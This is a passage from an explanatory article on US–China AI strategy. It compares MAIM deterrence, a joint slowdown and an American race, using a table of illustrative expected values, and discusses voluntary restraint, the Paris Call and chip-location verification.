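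Joint research on AI safety needs neither inspections nor threats, and Rendall and colleagues think it might succeed even if efforts to limit AI fail. It would make losing control of AI less likely, but it would do little to reassure a country that mainly fears an obedient American superintelligence.

### Delaney's three outcomes

Delaney compares three possible outcomes of the contest between the United States and China. In the first, MAIM escalates into a nuclear war. In the second, MAIM succeeds, and the two countries negotiate a long joint slowdown. In the third, China doesn't attack, and the United States races to superintelligence alone.

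In Delaney's comparison, the value of either a slowdown or an American race is the chance of solving alignment (making AI reliably do what people intend) multiplied by the value of the future that would follow. A slowdown gives extra time to solve alignment and would lead to a future that the United States and China share, while the race gives no extra time and would lead to one that the United States dominates. Delaney doesn't put numbers on these chances and values, and says that reasonable people can disagree greatly about them.

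Some invented numbers illustrate how much the answer depends on these judgements. Suppose a good future under American domination is worth 100, a good shared future is worth 70, and nuclear war and a failure of alignment are both worth 0. Suppose also that the chance of solving alignment is 50% in a race and 80% in a slowdown. Racing then has an expected value of 50, and a peaceful slowdown has one of 56. If w is the chance that MAIM leads to nuclear war, MAIM is better than racing when 56(1 − w) is more than 50, so w must be below about 11%. The table changes one assumption at a time.

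| Assumption | Value of racing | Value of a peaceful slowdown | MAIM is better if its risk of nuclear war is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 50 | 56 | 11% |
| The chance of solving alignment in a race is only 20% | 20 | 56 | 64% |
| A shared future is worth only 60 | 50 | 48 | Never better |
| Racing also has a 10% chance of causing nuclear war | 45 | 56 | 20% |

Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible without a long pause could therefore accept a serious risk of war, while a person who strongly dislikes the idea of sharing the future with China might prefer to race even if MAIM carried no risk of war.

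Hendrycks and Khoja's case depends mostly on the last row, because they think a race would bring a high risk of war anyway. In Delaney's third outcome, China doesn't attack, so that risk is left out, but a government that chose to race couldn't count on China not attacking. *Against racing to AGI* leaves open whether racing or deterrence adds more to the risk of nuclear escalation.

The three outcomes don't include a verified limit reached without threats of sabotage. Such a limit might offer the same 56 as the slowdown with a lower risk of war, but it might be less likely to happen. Delaney acknowledges that a full comparison would have to include other strategies, and that less extreme outcomes are possible, such as a limited war or a race that nobody wins decisively.

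### Restraint in 2026

Events in 2026 offer a limited test of the paper's claim that voluntary restraint won't work. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. This was voluntary restraint by a leading developer, since no incident had forced the decision. But smaller-scale research continued, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in their response to Amodei's essay that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

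That is roughly 5% to 7% of the six weeks. The delay shows that a company will sometimes sacrifice something for safety, but not that companies can pause the race on their own. It is even weaker evidence about governments, whose armed forces want these capabilities.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, also fits the paper's prediction. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not, and an agreement without the two leading powers can't stop a race between them.

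Neither case tests Katzke and Futerman's alternative, since neither involved a verified agreement between the United States and China. The closest was the "joint guardrails" that Trump said he and Xi had agreed on in November. Neither government had publicly threatened to sabotage the other's AI projects beforehand, which suggests that talks can begin without a declared policy of deterrence. But agreeing to guardrails in principle is much easier than letting a rival's inspectors into a data centre, and Hendrycks and Khoja could still be right that governments won't go that far without a stronger reason.

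Verification technology has made some progress. The original paper proposed that AI chips could locate themselves by measuring how long signals take to reach them from known landmarks. The method would be accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that could indicate which country its chips were in, though customers could choose whether to install it. Such software would help to catch smugglers, but a chip's location doesn't show whether it is being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model.

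In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja described the methods states could use to verify each other's AI work as "early yet promising". In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still considered it an open question whether states could verify a limit on superintelligence, and whether they would accept the monitoring it required. They also expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would undermine both a treaty and MAIM.

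Delaney recommends investing in verification research whether one prefers MAIM or an American race. A government that wants to race may change its mind after a frightening accident, and it will then need a way to check that its rivals have stopped too.
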